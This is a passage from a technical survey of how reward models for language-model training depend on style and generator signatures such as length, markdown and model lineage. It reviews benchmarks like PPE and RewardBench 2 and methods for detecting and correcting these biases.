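The measure of response quality must not come from the reward model or from anyone swayed by style. For code, it could be the share of unit tests that a program passes, and for factual questions, the number of errors that annotators find. A right-or-wrong label is too coarse because it treats a solution with one small mistake the same as one that is wrong throughout.

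### A signature can also lower accuracy

A reward model can depend heavily on signatures without being more accurate across generators. Let $c$ be the reward gap that the better response earns through its content, and $f$ the bonus that generator A gets over generator B for its signature. If A wrote the better response in a share $\pi$ of the pairs, then

$$\mathrm{acc} = \pi\,\sigma(c+f) + (1-\pi)\,\sigma(c-f).$$

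With $c = 0.45$ and $f = 1$, accuracy is 81% when A wrote the better response and 37% when B did. If A wrote the better response 93% of the time, overall accuracy is 78%. If A and B each wrote it half the time, overall accuracy is 59%, slightly below the 61% within one generator. A tester who saw only these last two accuracies might conclude that the signature didn't matter.

It is therefore better to report the two directions separately and record the rewards. If the right answer's reward is higher by an average of 1.4 when A is right and B is wrong, and by 0.2 when B is right and A is wrong, then being correct adds 0.8 to the reward and coming from A adds 0.6. Some of that 0.6 could be deserved, for example if A's right answers are also clearer.

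The reward model's intended use determines which accuracy matters. Best-of-N sampling and policy training usually compare responses from one generator at a time, while a developer who filters data from many language models needs accuracy across generators.

### Both kinds of pair in one benchmark

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contains both kinds of pair. Its correctness part uses five benchmarks with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses. Each prompt has 32 responses, all from one of these models. Frick and colleagues drew five pairs from each set of 32, pairing a right response with a wrong one. They generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more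 than 90% of the responses were right.

The human-preference part has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of responses from 20 language models. Here are the scores of several reward models and of a rule that always picks the longer response:

| Reward model | Correctness, one generator | Human votes, two generators | Votes won by the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
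| OffsetBias, Llama 3 8B | 64% | 59.1% | 54.0% |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 61.0% | 52.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 62.4% | 54.7% |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 62.1% | 45.8% |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 56% | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| Starling 34B | – | 62.9% | 39.2% |
| Always pick the longer | 46% | 59.8% | 6.1% |

The length rule gains 14 points from the first column to the second, while the reward models change by 5 points or less. This small change doesn't show that the reward models ignore signatures, because the two parts have different prompts and labels, and votes are hard to predict. Even the best group of language model judges agrees with only 68.6% of the votes.

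Comparing two reward models on both parts is more informative, because each part is equally hard for both models. InternLM2 20B beats InternLM2 7B by three points on correctness but trails it by one on votes. The smaller model also does worse when the shorter response won, so a preference for longer responses may explain some of its score on votes.

Using one generator doesn't remove every style cue, because a generator's responses to the same prompt still vary in length. The length rule scores 31% on PPE's coding problems, so always picking the shorter response would score about 69%. Only OffsetBias scores higher, at 74%. A high score on these pairs could therefore reflect a preference for short responses.

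Skywork Gemma has the lowest accuracy of any reward model on individual human votes, yet its ranking of the 20 generators correlates at 0.95 with the voters' ranking. Averaging over many battles turns a slight but consistent preference into a reliable ranking, whether the preference is for quality or for a signature. A tester who checks only whether a reward model ranks new generators correctly learns little about how it judges their individual responses.

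Frick and colleagues then used nine reward models to choose training pairs for copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and collected 12,190 Arena votes on the resulting policy models. A reward model's accuracy on human votes predicted its policy model's Arena score better than its accuracy on correctness did, although the training compared only responses from one generator. This may be because the Arena scores also came from human votes, and people care about presentation. When Frick and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for style, the correlations with human-vote accuracy fell slightly, while those with correctness didn't change. With only nine reward models, such small changes are uncertain.

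### Choosing generators that reverse the cue

Editing a response to reverse a style cue can damage its content. A tester can instead look for unseen generators whose better responses are naturally shorter or plainer than those in the training data. For example, if the chosen response was usually longer in training, the tester could pair a strong generator that writes briefly with a weak one that writes at length.

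The tester can confirm that the cue is reversed by checking that the frozen style-only baseline scores below 50% on the new pairs. The tester also needs pairs from other unseen generators where the cue keeps its old direction, matched to the reversed pairs on quality. Suppose a reward model scores 78% when the cue has its old direction. If it scores 76% on the reversed pairs while the baseline falls to 35%, its high accuracy did not come from those cues. If the reward model falls to 55% on the reversed pairs, much of its apparent transfer depended on the cues.

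The tester should repeat the test with several reversed pairs, using concise generators from different families. In a single pair, the concise generator could belong to a family that the reward model scores higher for other reasons, which would hide the effect of reversing length. If no strong generator writes briefly by default, the tester can prompt one to do so and check the content in the same way as for edited responses.

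The PPE votes won by the shorter response give a rough version of this test. Starling ranks third among the reward models on all votes but scores 39% on this subset. Nemotron does worse than the length rule on all votes but has the best score on this subset. The shorter response won roughly 40% of all votes. If the subset includes all of these, Starling was right about 79% of the time when the longer response won, and Nemotron about 57%. So Starling depends strongly on length, or on something correlated with it, and Nemotron has a slight tendency in the opposite direction.

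Selecting votes by their outcome can understate how well a reward model predicts preferences. If voters pick the longer of two equally good responses 56% of the time, always picking the longer one is the best possible prediction, yet it scores 0% on the votes for the shorter one. Selecting pairs by generator avoids this, provided that the tester keeps all of the chosen generators' pairs, including those where the longer response won.

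Another partial reversal comes from RewardBench's harder chat set. It draws on LLMBar, a dataset that includes deliberately misleading pairs. One way to make such a pair, which Malik and colleagues also followed for RewardBench 2, is to alter the prompt slightly and use a response to the altered prompt as the wrong answer. The wrong answer can then be well written but off topic. Lin and colleagues tested three explicit reward models, all built on Gemma 2B:

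| Training data | Ordinary chat | Harder chat |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 95.8% | 46.6% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 89.6% | 35.9% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs | 89.3% | 40.4% |

The reward model trained on Arena votes had an accuracy well below 50%. Difficult pairs alone would only push accuracy towards 50%, so something in the wrong responses raised their scores. Lin and colleagues didn't measure style, so it could have been polish, length or a closer match to some words in the prompt.

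### How the benchmarks pair their responses

*RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on chat, reasoning and safety, with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. The chosen response often comes from a stronger model than the rejected one. The $\pi$ in the earlier formula is then close to 1, so a reward model that favours the stronger model's signature gains on nearly every such pair.

The mathematics part has a similar problem, because right and wrong solutions differ in format. RewardMATH (Kim et al., 2024) was created in response to such style differences. According to Malik and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, it compares more than two solutions and scores them by correctness. With several wrong solutions, a cue that separates the right solution from only one of them isn't enough to pick it out. But if all the wrong solutions share a format that the right one lacks, adding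 more of them doesn't help.

The responses in RewardBench 2 come from 20 language models and some human writers, and in most of its tasks the right response and the three wrong ones can come from different generators. A reward model therefore can't pick the right answer throughout the benchmark just by telling two generators' styles apart. But stronger models probably wrote more of the right answers in mathematics, so a reward model that prefers the style they share could still score higher there.

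The subsets also differ in how their wrong responses were produced. In mathematics and precise instruction following, the wrong responses are ordinary failures. In Focus, all three wrong responses answer an altered prompt, and in Factuality, some come from models told to include subtle errors. A reward model might detect traces of these methods instead of the faults themselves, as it might with the errors GPT-4o inserted in RM-Bench.

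Two Skywork reward models have mathematics scores on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and PPE. The raw scores aren't comparable, because guessing gives 25% on RewardBench 2 and 50% on the others. To convert them, suppose that rewards for right and wrong responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. The chance that the right response beats three wrong ones, and the chance that it beats one, are

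$$P_4 = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z)\,\Phi(z+d)^3\,dz, \qquad P_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. A score of 62.8% among four gives a $d$ of about 1.25, which corresponds to 81% between two. The RewardBench figures below are those that Wu and colleagues reported in *reWordBench*, before and after they swapped the answer formats:

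| Mathematics score | Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork, Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95% | 91% |
| RewardBench, formats swapped | 73% | 71% |
| RewardBench 2, four responses | 62.8% | 70.5% |
| RewardBench 2, converted to two | about 81% | about 86% |
| PPE, one generator | 70% | 63% |

Both reward models score highest where the right and wrong solutions have different formats and lowest where one generator wrote both solutions. Swapping RewardBench's formats lowers the scores to within 3 to 8 points of the PPE scores. This fits the view that formats and signatures inflate accuracy across generators. But PPE excludes the easiest problems, so part of the difference may not come from style.

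The two reward models also change order, with the Gemma model ahead by about five points on RewardBench 2 after conversion but behind by seven on PPE. It may be better at recognising a strong model's solution than at finding the right solution among one model's attempts. The reversal could also be due to the benchmarks using different problems. A tester could check by taking PPE prompts that two generators share and pairing one generator's right solutions first with its own wrong ones, then with the other generator's wrong ones.

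### Training on some generators and testing on others

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback prompts with responses from 17 language models. The unseen generators were Gemma 2 2B, OLMo 2 7B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Mistral Instruct v0.2, which all responded to the same prompts. They excluded the Llama and Qwen families from this group because the reward models were built on them. They tested every combination of familiar and new prompts with familiar and new generators to separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of new generators.

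They measured agreement on new prompts or generators with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of response pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, accuracy is $(1+\tau)/2$. On their charts, $\tau$ is roughly 0.55 to 0.72 for new prompts with familiar generators and roughly 0.45 to 0.62 for familiar prompts with new generators. These ranges correspond to accuracies of about 78% to 86% for new prompts and 73% to 81% for new generators, so accuracy seems to be around five percentage points lower with new generators than with new prompts.

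The loss is modest, but that doesn't show that the reward models judge substance. ArmoRM labelled both the training and test responses, and it strongly favoured bold text in the editing tests by Zhang and colleagues. A reward model that learned this preference would therefore keep its accuracy. The loss also doesn't prove that the reward models relied on signatures. The four new generators are all small, so their responses may be closer in quality and harder to rank.

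*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) likewise found that unfamiliar responses reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did, but it left changes in style to future work. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes the problem as one of output style, noting that Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models write longer responses. But it also lists quality, along with length and structure, as a difference between generators, so any of these could cause a drop in accuracy.

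Lin and colleagues provide a less controlled but revealing comparison. They trained explicit reward models on three datasets and tested each on the others. In Anthropic's data, both responses come from the company's own models, while each Arena vote compares two language models. These are the results for Gemma 2B:

| Training data | Anthropic's pairs | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pairs | 70.4% | 67.4% |
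| Arena votes | 54.2% | 74.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 58.0% | 74.4% |

The reward model trained on UltraFeedback predicts Arena votes as accurately as the one trained on Arena votes. On Anthropic's pairs, however, it is 12 points less accurate than the model trained on those pairs, and the model trained on Arena votes is barely above chance. The model trained on Anthropic's pairs is only three points less accurate on Arena votes than on those pairs.

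One would expect that asymmetry if a reward model trained on pairs from different generators learns to use signatures, which are much less useful when one company's models wrote both responses. Another good explanation is that many of Anthropic's labels concern harmlessness, which a reward model may learn little about from ordinary Arena votes. Testing only on the helpfulness pairs would help to separate the two explanations.

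None of these studies measured the style of the new generators' responses or matched it to the training data, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Hong and colleagues' design could do this with a few changes. The tester would replace ArmoRM's labels with answer keys or unit tests, and choose some unseen generators that preserve the training data's length and markdown cues and others that reverse them. The test would include response pairs from one generator and pairs from two, matched on quality. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at around 75% accuracy would require about 1,200 independent pairs in each group.

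## Testing whether reward rises with resemblance to a model family

Responses matched on length and markdown still have many features that reflect which model wrote them, and nobody can list them all. A language model's probabilities can measure how closely a response resembles its own writing without such a list, because the model usually assigns higher probability to text like its own. Fein and colleagues used these probabilities to test whether reward models favour responses that are typical of particular language models.

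### Measuring how typical a response is

A language model $m$ reads a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token at a time and gives each token $y_t$ a probability based on everything before it. Adding up the logarithms and dividing by the response's size in bytes gives a score:

$$s_m(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{bytes}(y)}\sum_t \ln P_m(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes the scores comparable, since language models split the same text into different tokens.

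A high score doesn't yet show resemblance to $m$ in particular, because text full of common phrases is probable under every model. Fein and colleagues therefore subtracted the median score from a panel of other language models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y\mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p\neq m}\, s_p(y\mid x).$$

Suppose a response is 1,000 bytes long, its negative log-likelihood is 400 nats (units of natural logarithm) under $m$, and the panel median is 450 nats. Then $s_m$ is −0.40, the panel's score is −0.45 and $\Delta s_m$ is +0.05. On average, $m$ gives each byte a probability about 5% higher than the panel does. A more predictable response of the same length, with 200 nats under $m$ and a panel median of 250, would also get +0.05.

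Finally, the tester computes the Spearman correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward, which compares how the two measures rank the responses. The test requires token probabilities from the language models, which Fein and colleagues couldn't get for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The tester doesn't need to know who wrote each response.

### Correlations for ten language models

They tested the same five reward models as in their length experiment. The texts came from one of Allen AI's Tulu 3 preference datasets, in which 24 generators answer real users' prompts. They took 2,400 pairs, or 4,800 responses, and measured resemblance to ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each correlation has a 95% margin of about 0.02 to 0.03:

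| Resemblance to | Allen AI, Llama 8B | Skywork V2, Llama 8B | Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
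| Gemma 2 2B | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The average correlation is weak. Its square, the share of variance in reward ranks associated with resemblance, is about 1%. Every reward model also has at least one correlation with a magnitude of 0.2 or more, and Fein and colleagues put the share for these at roughly 4% to 16%.

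If resemblance and reward follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.1 means that the response more typical of the model family, out of two random responses, gets the higher reward 53% of the time. The figure is 58% for a correlation of 0.25 and 62% for 0.37.

The correlations stayed significant when Fein and colleagues used Pearson correlations, used the panel's mean instead of its median, or divided by tokens or characters. They also stayed significant with smaller panels, including one without Qwen2.5 7B, and with the language models' thinking mode on or off. But none of these checks tests whether typical responses were also better.

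The negative correlations need some care too. If the panel score is an average, then with ten language models

$$\Delta s_m = \tfrac{10}{9}\,(s_m - \bar s),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average over all ten. These values add up to zero for every response, so their covariances with reward also add up to zero. A reward that rises with resemblance to Qwen2.5 7B must then fall with resemblance to some other model, even if the reward model has nothing against that model's style. Using the median loosens this constraint but probably doesn't remove it.

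### The signs don't follow families

Correlations between resemblance and reward differ within model families, which suggests that the reward models don't favour whole families. Resemblance to Qwen2.5 7B goes with higher reward for all five reward models, while resemblance to Qwen2.5 0.5B goes with lower reward. For the three Skywork models, reward also rises with resemblance to Llama 3.1 but falls with resemblance to Llama 2. The reward models seem instead to prefer text that newer or stronger models assign high probability to. Gemma 3 12B doesn't fit this pattern, since it is newer and larger than Qwen2.5 7B but has correlations near zero.

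There is also no sign here that reward models favour responses that resemble their own base model's. For the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, reward has a correlation of 0.06 with resemblance to Qwen3 8B and 0.17 with resemblance to Llama 3.1 8B. For the smallest Skywork model, the correlation with resemblance to its own base model is slightly negative.

A fairer test compares two reward models on the same two language models, which cancels any general advantage of one kind of text. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models suit this because they share a training pipeline. Their correlations with their own bases are 0.19 and 0.06, and with each other's bases 0.08 and 0.17. The own-base premium is

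$$\frac{0.19 + 0.06}{2} - \frac{0.08 + 0.17}{2} = 0.$$

These two reward models give higher scores to some of the same kinds of text, and neither gives extra reward to text typical of its own base model.

### What holding quality fixed would add

That shared preference could be a preference for quality. Suppose reward has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, and quality has a correlation of 0.4 with resemblance to Qwen2.5 7B. If these relations are linear and nothing else connects reward to resemblance, reward and resemblance will have a correlation of 0.24. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B has this same correlation, which quality could therefore produce without any sensitivity to style. If quality and resemblance had a correlation of only 0.1, quality would account for only 0.06 of the 0.24.

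Topic could have a similar effect, because these correlations pool responses to different prompts, as the early plots of reward against length did. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes this problem. The tester can then fit

$$r_1 - r_2 = a\,(q_1 - q_2) + b\,(\Delta s_{m,1} - \Delta s_{m,2}) + c\,(\ell_1 - \ell_2) + \text{error},$$

where $q$ is an independent measure of quality and $\ell$ is length. A positive $b$ means that of two equally good, equally long responses, the one more typical of $m$ tends to get the higher reward. For code, $q$ could be the share of unit tests passed. If $q$ misses some of the quality, $b$ will still include part of its effect, so a small positive $b$ isn't conclusive.

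Quality can't explain every difference in the table, though. All five reward models scored the same 4,800 responses, but resemblance to Llama 2 7B correlates at −0.21 with the Skywork Llama model's rewards and +0.16 with DeBERTa's. DeBERTa scored 26.4% on RewardBench 2, barely above chance, when Fein and colleagues ran it, so its preferences probably reflect something other than quality, possibly length, which it strongly favors.

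The contrast between the two Llama-based reward models is more useful, because both judge content well. The Allen AI model's scores barely change with resemblance to Llama 2, while the Skywork model's scores fall. They share a base model, so the difference must come from their training. The Allen AI model's training data also included Tulu preference data, which may contain some of the test responses. That model has probably already been trained on responses from many of the 24 generators.

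### Lineage in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models' preferences depend on which model wrote the response. They collected responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen score them. Reward scales differ, so they converted each reward model's scores into a ranking of the eight responses to each prompt. On average, reward models ranked responses from their own base model or its relatives higher than other reward models did. Malik and colleagues describe the preference as slight, though it was statistically significant.

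The eight responses could differ in quality, but each comparison is between reward models judging the same text, so a better response should rise in every model's ranking. This makes the result stronger evidence of a lineage preference than the correlations are. Quality could still explain part of it. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 7B were better at the mathematics in RewardBench 2 than those built on Llama 3.1 8B, so they might score Qwen's responses higher for good mathematics that the others miss.

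Reward models trained on the Tulu preference mix, which includes Tulu's responses, favoured Tulu's responses more than reward models trained on Skywork data did. Malik and colleagues still found a preference for the base model's responses when they separated the reward models by training data.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the zero premium between the two Skywork models. A small average preference across many reward models can be absent from one pair, and text typical of a model isn't the same as text written by it. The newer Skywork models also learned from far more preference data, which may have weakened the influence of their base models.

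### When the policy model has a different lineage

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train a policy model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy model started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows reward models trained for one epoch at the same learning rate. Two numbers in a cell are from two reward models:

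| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 59.1 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9, 71.9 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

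With the same preference data, the policy models scored 3 to 6 points lower when the reward model was built on Llama Instruct instead of Tulu. One policy model barely improved on its starting score, even though its reward model had the highest benchmark score of the 17. Using a different penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't eliminate the difference. Scores fell less when the policy and reward models shared a lineage but the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

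Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style may partly explain this, but the best-of-16 results make a simple version of that explanation unlikely. Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote those responses too, and the Llama-based reward models chose better among them than the Tulu-based models did. So the Llama-based models could recognise Tulu's better responses despite being unfamiliar with its writing.

A fixed bonus for familiar writing couldn't cause the gap either, because it cancels out when one model writes all the responses. But if the bonus varies between responses, a reward model that favours Llama Instruct's habits could gradually push a Tulu policy model towards them, whether or not its answers improve. A tester could measure $\Delta s_m$ for Llama Instruct on the policy model's responses throughout training. If resemblance and reward rise while task scores stall, that would support this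 explanation.

Fein and colleagues also warn that a reward model may inflate rewards for a policy model from its own lineage, whatever the quality of its responses. Malik and colleagues found that such pairs trained better, so any inflation didn't outweigh the advantages of a match. But "lineage" is narrow here, since Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. This result therefore shows little about what happens between families such as Llama and Qwen.

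### Inherited values

A reward model might favour responses from its own family for their content rather than their style. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. One-word answers leave almost no room for differences in layout, length or phrasing, so familiarity with a family's style is unlikely to explain these rankings.

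They then trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same 77,000 Skywork pairs with the same settings. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In runs on another dataset, the gap shrank substantially only after roughly 100,000 pairs or more. In an exploratory comparison with Qwen, a gap remained after 100,000 pairs.

Christian and colleagues also note that, under mild conditions, the formula for a DPO model's implicit reward works for any two language models, so one can treat the second as a version of the first trained on that reward. This complicates the meaning of $\Delta s_m$. Apart from the division by bytes, $\Delta s_m$ is much like the logarithm in that formula, with the panel as the reference model, so it also resembles a reward that would turn a typical panel member into $m$. If Qwen's developers trained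 Qwen2.5 7B towards preferences like those in the reward models' data, the model and the reward models would agree about which responses are good, and the correlation would be positive even if the reward models had never learned Qwen's style.

### Shared taste or own-model preference

Research on language model judges helps separate a judge's preference for its own text from a preference that all judges share. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five language models each chose between descriptions of products, papers and films written by humans and by the same five models. After adjusting for how appealing each writer's text was across judges and for each judge's overall preference for model-written text, the extra preference for a judge's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

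The judges' shared preference was much larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. The test had a 97% chance of detecting an own-model preference of five points, so these models are unlikely to have a large one. They date from 2024 or earlier and are judges rather than reward models. Żatuchin, who runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, acknowledges a commercial interest in the question.

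Other studies do find family preferences. According to Żatuchin's review, Awuni and colleagues (2026) measured an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points for responses from the judge's own model family, even though no judge scored its own responses. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that when strong judges preferred their own answers on verifiable tasks, those answers were usually correct.

Żatuchin's method would also work for reward models. The tester needs several reward models from each family and responses from generators in the same families, with response quality held fixed. Adding reward models and generators helps more than adding prompts, because much of the noise comes from how a particular reward model scores a particular generator's responses.

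### Applying the test to an unseen generator

A shared preference can keep a reward model's accuracy high on an unseen generator, just as a preference for its own family can. The tester should therefore measure how closely each response resembles the output of the language models that usually wrote the chosen responses in training, as well as that of the reward model's base. The tester can then repeat the agreement split described earlier, using resemblance instead of length as the cue. If accuracy is much lower on pairs where the better response has the lower resemblance, and the two groups of pairs match on quality gap, length and markdown, the reward model probably relies on resemblance.

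When a closed model's token probabilities aren't available, a classifier trained to identify which model wrote a response can provide a rough substitute. Researchers can also fine-tune an open model on the closed model's responses and compare the probabilities it assigns to a response before and after fine-tuning. The difference indicates how closely the response resembles the closed model's output in both style and content.

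## Correcting a style bias and checking that another has not replaced it

Once the tests show that a reward model relies on a style cue, its developer can try to weaken that reliance by changing the training data, the architecture or the finished model. Any of these corrections can also remove useful information or leave the model relying on a different cue, so the developer needs to test it again.

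### Correcting the training data or the architecture

*RRM* adds training pairs in which style can't predict the label. Each pair compares a response written for the prompt with one written for a different prompt, and the off-topic response always loses. Suppose a 300-word response and a 50-word response were written for different prompts. Each wins on its own prompt and loses on the other's, so a preference for length doesn't help the reward model with these pairs.

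Singhal and colleagues' mismatched pairs, described earlier, worked in a similar way and weakened the link between reward and length without removing it. Part of the link may have survived because such pairs are easy to judge. Once a reward model confidently recognises off-topic responses, the added pairs no longer reduce its preference for the longer of two on-topic responses. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that *RRM*'s guarantee depends on both an assumed causal diagram and the rule that the off-topic response loses.

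ODIN (2024) instead changes the reward model's architecture by adding a separate output for length, which the developer discards after training. ODIN predicted human choices on WebGPT less accurately than an ordinary reward model did.

If better responses really do tend to be longer, removing a score's correlation with length limits how closely the score can match quality. When quality and length have a correlation of $\rho$, a score uncorrelated with length can have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ with quality. For a $\rho$ of 0.5, the maximum is about 0.87.

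### Removing a length direction from a finished model

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. They edit the vector $h$ that summarises the prompt and response just before the reward model turns it into a score. To find the direction in which this vector changes with length, they use the correct math solutions from their length test. They average the vectors for the verbose solutions and for the concise ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the difference to length 1. The result is a probe, $p$. They then remove the part of $h$ that lies along it:

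$$h_{\mathrm{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

They use $\alpha = 1$ for length, which removes the entire component along $p$. With several probes, they first make the directions perpendicular to one another and then subtract the component along each.

If the reward model computes its score by multiplying $h$ by weights $u$, the correction changes the reward to

$$r_{\mathrm{null}} = r - \alpha\,(p^\top h)(u^\top p).$$

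Here $p^\top h$ measures how strongly the reward model represents the response as verbose, and $u^\top p$ measures how much verbosity raises the reward. Suppose a long response has a $p^\top h$ of 3. If $u^\top p$ is 0.2, the correction lowers its reward by 0.6, and if $u^\top p$ is −0.2, the correction raises it by 0.6. The method can therefore correct reward models that favour long responses as well as those that penalise them.

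Fein and colleagues tested both kinds. The gap in the table is accuracy when the correct math solution is verbose minus accuracy when it is concise, in percentage points:

| Reward model | Gap before | Gap after | RewardBench 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 26.4%, 24.2% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 69.8%, 69.0% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 85.4%, 85.4% |
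| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 89.4%, 89.5% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 79.8%, 77.9% |

All five gaps shrank, but DeBERTa's did so because its accuracy with verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. It had relied almost entirely on its preference for length to identify correct answers.

On RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and response length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Mean accuracy across the five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful loss because it is within five percentage points. That margin is generous, since they chose it to match the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

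The correlation with length rose slightly for the four newer models, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 for the Allen AI model. Fein and colleagues expected this, because these models had penalised verbosity in the math test and the correction restores some reward to long responses. But the correlation pools responses to different prompts and was already positive, so it can't show whether the change was an improvement.

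Best-of-N sampling provides a better check. Llama 3.2 1B generated 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model chose one response before correction and one after. For open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built new probes from the longest and shortest responses to 293 other prompts. The average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In length-controlled comparisons, the responses chosen after correction beat those chosen before it for four of the reward models, but won only 46.2% of the time for the Allen AI model.

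On math problems, mean best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of this gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other reward model changed by more than 0.2 points. A Llama model wrote all the candidates, so these results don't show whether the correction works as well on responses from other model families.

### Editing individual neurons or features

CIRM, by Shinoda and colleagues, targets five cues at once: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. For each cue, it finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with the cue, positively or negatively, across 500 examples from RewardBench. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM sets those neurons to their median values from the same examples, so their activity no longer varies with the cue.

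The method edits less than 2% of the neurons, and its effects on RM-Bench were small:

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, Gemma 2 2B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| with CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| with CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| with a length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| with length calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

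Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM avoids the losses on Easy pairs that other corrections cause. For FsfairX, CIRM avoided these losses but did not reduce the dependence on style, since the gap between Easy and Hard grew by about a point. It also only slightly narrowed the gap in FsfairX's accuracy linked to exclamation marks, described earlier, from 19.7 points to 19.3.

CIRM helped more when Shinoda and colleagues used the corrected rewards to choose DPO training pairs for Llama 3 8B. With GRM as the reward model, the policy model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 47.5% to 50.1%, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, while its responses stayed about the same length. A length penalty of 0.001 per character raised the length-controlled win rate further, to 44.5%, but lowered the ordinary win rate to 40.2%. The better correction therefore depends on whether the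 developer wants to match the judge's preferences as they are or with length held equal.

SteerRM works on internal features rather than single neurons. Switching off ten markdown features in the Skywork model had a clearer effect on style than CIRM did, but the two papers tested different reward models and SteerRM targeted only markdown.

### When a correction goes too far

The length calibration in the table comes from Huang and colleagues' *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025). It estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it from the reward of each response of that length. In FsfairX, this replaced a strong preference for elaborate responses with a preference for plain ones, while the average of the three scores stayed at 71.3%.

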